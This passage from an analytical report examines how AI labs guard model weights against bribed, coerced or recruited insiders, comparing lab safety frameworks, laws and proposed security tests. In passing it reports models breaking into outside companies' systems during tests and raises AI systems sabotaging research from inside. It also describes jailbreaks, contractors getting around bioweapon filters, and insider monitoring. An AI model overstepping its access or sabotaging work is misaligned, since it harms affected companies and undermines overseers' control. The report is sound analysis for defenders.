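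Waiting until a theft occurs can also leave a lab too little time to prepare. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that screening pipelines and a cleared workforce take a long time to build, so a lab that expects to need ISL4 or ISL5 has to start years ahead. If it suddenly needed clearances, it would have to relax its security rules or lose researchers.

### Warnings from governments

Governments know things about recruiters that no lab can find out, such as which officers are active and sometimes whom they have approached. Intelligence officials apparently alerted Twitter to its engineer. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports second among their top ten priorities. It also calls for governments to share classified intelligence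 with labs and for vetting designed for sensitive AI work, though vetting did not make the top ten.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping firms guard against foreign spies, but some executives say this help is often one-sided. Classification is one obstacle, because officials can't give a classified warning to a security chief who has no clearance. Clearing two or three people at each lab would be far easier than clearing its researchers.

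A specific warning would greatly reduce the base-rate problem. Suppose an agency tells a lab that a foreign service has recruited one of 20 named people, and the lab's software, with the same 90% and 1% rates, flags one of them. The chance that this person is the insider is about 83%, compared with 3.5% without the warning. But that assumes the agency is right. If such warnings were correct only one time in ten, the chance would fall to about 31%, which would justify a closer look at the person's logs but not a dismissal.

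## How AI labs' stated protections compare with the cases

Anthropic has been more explicit than the other leading AI labs about which of its employees it doesn't expect to stop. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have either named a broad class of attacker or described good security in general terms, without specifying whether that covers an engineer who has taken a bribe.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

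Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Earlier versions set protection standards called AI Safety Levels. The security standard for the third level, ASL-3, covered theft of model weights by criminal gangs, corporate spies and Anthropic employees, but not by states that specifically targeted the company.

Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy shows that the company narrowed ASL-3 on 14 May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. Making the standard easier to meet just before having to meet it looks bad, although a company is also most likely to reread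 a standard closely at that point.

Anthropic's standard excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Other insiders were "basic" and generally in scope. At a lab with 5,000 staff, 50 of whom can read the weights, the standard would cover theft by the other 4,950, who would first have to get past the access controls, but not by the 50. If many more people could request temporary access, the excluded group would be larger. An assistant with no access was also out of scope if a foreign government had recruited them.

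The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. The first danger that triggered ASL-3 was that many people with basic scientific training might use an unguarded model to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get unguarded access through a jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also said that the few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to the risk. The second danger was that AI systems might sabotage Anthropic's research from the inside, which doesn't require theft.

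The argument is reasonable for the dangers it addresses. An amateur who wants help with a weapon would find it easier to trick a public chatbot than to bribe an engineer. But a foreign government that wants to run and retrain the model itself gets little from a jailbreak, and recruiting an engineer might be its best option. Theft also isn't unlikely just because few employees could steal the model, since a recruiter needs only one of them.

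People have since argued online about whether the excluded group includes data-centre staff at Anthropic's cloud partners. Some count everyone with physical or digital access to the machines that process the weights, which could be thousands of people. Others count only people with authority to access the weights, which includes almost none of the partners' staff. The bribery cases support the wider count, because the insiders at C&M and many of those at Coinbase worked for outside firms, and the C&M thieves did far more than the operator had authority to do.

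### What Anthropic's 2026 policy adds

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the detailed lists of required controls for future models, which it had found too rigid. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally. The company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so the 2025 exclusion presumably still applies to them.

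Anthropic's toughest language on insiders is in its recommendations for when AI can replace a lab's whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. At that point, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. That wording covers everyone up to the chief executive. Security should also be roughly at RAND's SL4. For models that can only help amateurs make known weapons, Anthropic recommends only precautions against theft by opportunists.

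Anthropic aims to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats, including "concerning behavior by insiders". It counts its AI systems as insiders too. This monitoring might have caught someone like Linwei Ding, whose uploads Google had recorded but not examined. It would also produce many false alarms, unless AI reviewers turn out to be much better than people at clearing them. Anthropic describes such goals as public targets against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments.

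Anthropic also suggests that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. That may be right for catastrophic misuse, the policy's subject, but it is a doubtful guide to who recruits employees. Tokyo Electron was a TSMC supplier from a friendly country when one of its employees collected TSMC's secrets. A rival lab could follow every safety rule and still want to know how another lab trains its models.

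### The other labs' frameworks

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security based on RAND's levels: roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders. On that reading, the framework calls for protection against recruited employees only when a model can greatly accelerate AI research, even if an earlier model is already dangerous in a criminal's hands.

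The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead listed practices such as giving staff the least access they need, layering defences and having outside auditors check security, without tying them to a class of attacker. In June 2025 OpenAI said that its protections for models with advanced biological knowledge included an insider-risk programme and controls on outgoing data. These protections therefore seem to cover recruited insiders, but OpenAI named no attacker budget or skill level that an outsider could use to judge whether the programme is good enough.

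Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 promised to restrict its riskiest models to a small group of experts and to protect them against hacking and theft. For the most dangerous category, Meta promised this only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The framework did not name any attackers.

xAI said in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to keep critical model information from "a motivated non-state actor". A gang that bribed an engineer would fit that description, but an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service would not. If the allegations in xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li, filed the same month, are true, one employee with no state behind him got confidential files out. xAI could reply that the files weren't what it meant by critical model information.

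### Staff, passes and buildings

The labs have done more to secure their staff and offices than their frameworks suggest. By mid-2025 OpenAI had begun a system it calls "information tenting". Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* describes limits on who may see sensitive work and where staff may discuss it, as well as fingerprint checks at office doors. Connecting OpenAI's computers to outside systems also requires approval. According to Constantin, by November 2026 OpenAI had turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and kept private meeting rooms in separate areas from public ones, with different access rules.

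OpenAI has also hired from the CIA. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. These people know how intelligence services recruit, and they can probably get a government agency to respond to them. A recording device still got into an executive conference room in September 2026.

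Wilkins points out that OpenAI may have been as worried about rivals as about spies. Meta was reportedly offering some OpenAI developers signing bonuses as high as nine figures. A $100 million bonus would be 200 times the illustrative $500,000 bribe that would tempt an engineer with shares. A company that can legally pay that much to hire someone has little need to bribe them for research insights. Tenting also helps against this kind of recruitment because it limits how much a departing researcher knows, and a lab can use it without proving bad intent.

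Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It hasn't said publicly whether the vetting covers debts or whether it vets employees again after hiring them.

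Anthropic's filing for its share sale is better evidence of the threat than most company statements because investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic wrote that people using false identities "have been" seeking jobs at the company. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure existing staff, but companies list possible risks in these filings, so the warning doesn't show that anyone has tried to do so.

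Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This stops a recruited employee elsewhere in the company from reading a whiteboard or planting a microphone, but it does nothing about a recruit who works inside. It also lets anyone watching from nearby, as a Russian agent allegedly did at Palantir, see which employees are worth following.

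In August 2026 Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security after its models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The company didn't announce the move as a defence against recruited staff, though better containment and monitoring of models may also make it harder for an employee to misuse one.

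### What Anthropic's training delay was for

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay, from November to January, was mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the security of the new model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said the delay was not a response to an incident or a credible concern about one. In the quoted passage, he does not say which attackers the better security should stop, or whether they include recruited staff.

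Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of such a lead. If a theft of the weights would wipe out the whole lead, and nothing else mattered, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of theft by more than 12 to 23 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from six weeks' work, but the comparison leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, the benefit to alignment, and any security improvements that also protect later models.

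A commenter on the post asked how outsiders could know the pause was real, since Anthropic might have had no large model to pretrain at that point in its normal cycle. Another replied that an employee would expose a false claim made so publicly. That is a fair reply about whether training stopped, since many employees would notice, but a weaker one about whether the weights are now safer, since only a few people would know.

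### What laws and agreements require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most specific public rule on insiders at AI labs. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders. The code lists background checks for employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them, and training in recognising insider threats, but signatories can use other measures that achieve the same objectives. They must also report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, within five days.

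The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance with the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Background checks at hiring would still miss people who are bribed or coerced later.

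California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties", which includes bribed employees. The law doesn't set a standard for that protection or require an outside audit. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it.

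California's SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer sold a copy to a foreign intelligence service, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt, which might not happen for years, if ever. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both laws focus on catastrophic harm and give little attention to algorithmic insights.

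The parent companies or leaders of all five labs, along with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. If the allegations about OpenAI's engineer are right, the microphone was already in the conference room on the day the company's president signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls cover what models can do and whether they break into systems. Mascellino does not mention staff vetting, bribery or stolen weights.

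The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarized its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But if companies let the outside auditor examine controls on staff as well as models, the accord would provide the independent check that California's law lacks.

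The US government has also offered help. A June 2026 presidential memorandum told the FBI and the intelligence agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, according to Government Executive (2026). Its stated aim was to get the best models to national security staff faster, but it also covered protecting systems against foreign theft. Closer contact would make it easier to pass on a warning about a particular employee.

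### Protections against each kind of recruitment

The table pairs each of the main ways of recruiting an insider with the control that fits it best. "None known" means no claim or result is public. A lab may have a measure it hasn't announced, or may have paid for a test without publishing the result.

| Recruitment method | Matching control | Public claim by a lab | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
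| Cash offer | Few people able to copy weights, a second approver, monitoring | Anthropic: temporary access with approval by others, and monitoring | None known; Anthropic planned outside exercises that include insiders |
| Job offer | Compartments, checks on departing staff | OpenAI: tented projects. Meta: closed building. Anthropic: clearance levels | Ding's trial exposed failures at Google |
| Relationship | Staff report contacts who ask about work | Anthropic: a programme that encourages staff to report risks | None known |
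| Debt or blackmail | Hardship loans, amnesty for a first breach, repeated vetting | Anthropic: strict vetting, with no public detail on debts. No known amnesty | None known |
| Threat to family | Duress signals, home security, moves to less sensitive work | None known | None known |
| Outsourced staff | Narrow access and vetting for vendors' workers | Anthropic: role-based permissions. EU code signatories: background checks on some contractors | Contractors got round Anthropic's limits in 2026 |

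Anthropic's entries for cash offers come mostly from a non-binding list of planned protections that it published in October 2024, though it said many were already in place. Engineers would get access to weights only for a limited time, after giving a reason, confirming the request with a hardware key and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would have tools that don't expose the weights. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait and to sweep its offices for listening devices. These controls appear to fit the staff whom ASL-3 leaves out well, so it would be useful to know how many Anthropic now applies to them.

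The outsourced-staff row is based on a real failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, then used Anthropic's models for purposes outside their work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without filters that block dangerous biological answers. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and shut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data.

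As far as is publicly known, no recruiter was involved, but one could have paid those contractors for the same access. Google also learned about Ding's presentation in Beijing from an outside tip. In both cases the company acted quickly after someone told it, but its own monitoring had not alerted it in time.

The table has the most entries for controls such as locks and logs, and the fewest for measures that help frightened employees. Labs may have hardship funds and lawyers on call without advertising them, because companies rarely publicise staff benefits. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it takes "protecting our technology, data and people seriously", which could include such help. But an amnesty can't weaken a blackmailer's threat if employees don't know about it. Labs could publicise most of these measures without making them less effective, as long as they kept the details of any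 duress code secret. Announcing an amnesty would also show recruiters that blackmail is less likely to work at that lab.

### Secrecy and untested claims

Labs have sensible reasons to hold back details about their security. A published list of the files that trigger an alarm would help a thief avoid them, and the names of the people who can read the weights would be even more useful to someone looking for an employee to bribe or coerce. Anthropic said in its 2024 plan that it had weighed transparency against the need to protect sensitive security information. Its current policy allows it to redact its regular Risk Reports to meet legal obligations, protect trade secrets and public safety, and preserve people's privacy.

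Keeping security controls secret protects a lab less well against insiders than against hackers. An engineer who requests access to the weights every week knows who approves the requests and how carefully they read them, and a bribed administrator may know every alarm. Secrecy still makes it harder for a recruiter to decide whom to approach, but once an employee agrees to help, the recruiter can ask them about the controls.

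Critics reply that nobody can judge an untested claim. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, made this point about Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had said that its normal safeguards would have prevented its models from breaking into outside systems, which Casar (2026) called "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs. His letter was about models, but the objection applies equally to a company's claim of strict vetting. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, judged in 2025 that most leading labs were unprepared for the most capable state attackers. IST runs a task force to help labs reach SL5, so it has a stake in the problem, and it too has to judge mostly from outside.

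This is difficult partly because the field hasn't agreed on how to run such a test. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for high-grade security testing second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the most important. The report discloses that several members of the team work for Irregular, which sells these services to labs. That is a reason to discount the ranking a little, but they are right that without a shared method, two labs could both claim to have passed a test and mean quite different things.

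Anthropic's policy requires some outside review. If a Risk Report covers a model that has reached the automated-research threshold, and redactions would stop a reader from judging the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish a commentary. Reviewers can't have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. The company also commissions a roughly annual check on whether it followed its own procedures, but not on whether those procedures work. Neither review has to include an attempt to extract model weights with an employee's help.

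Outside scrutiny also gives more people access to secrets. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants all leading labs to host embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, as Anthropic already does. An evaluator who reads unredacted reports knows things that a recruiter would pay for, and may earn much less than the lab's engineers. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped sharing fully unredacted Risk Reports with all employees who have regular clearance and promised to share them with at least 200, citing the need for more compartmentalisation as the company grows. The change reduces the number of people who could leak a report, but also the number who could notice if the public version were misleading.

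A lab could test its defences and publish the number of attempted thefts, the number caught and the average time taken to catch them, without revealing which alarms went off. For example, it could give outside testers the access of an ordinary infrastructure engineer and have them try 20 times to copy a harmless file the size of the weights. If the security team caught all 20 attempts, its true detection rate would probably be above 86%, because a team with an 86% rate has only about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. Testers can't reproduce the fear of someone whose child is in danger, or the patience of someone who copies a page a week for a year, so the results would be better evidence about bribery than about coercion.
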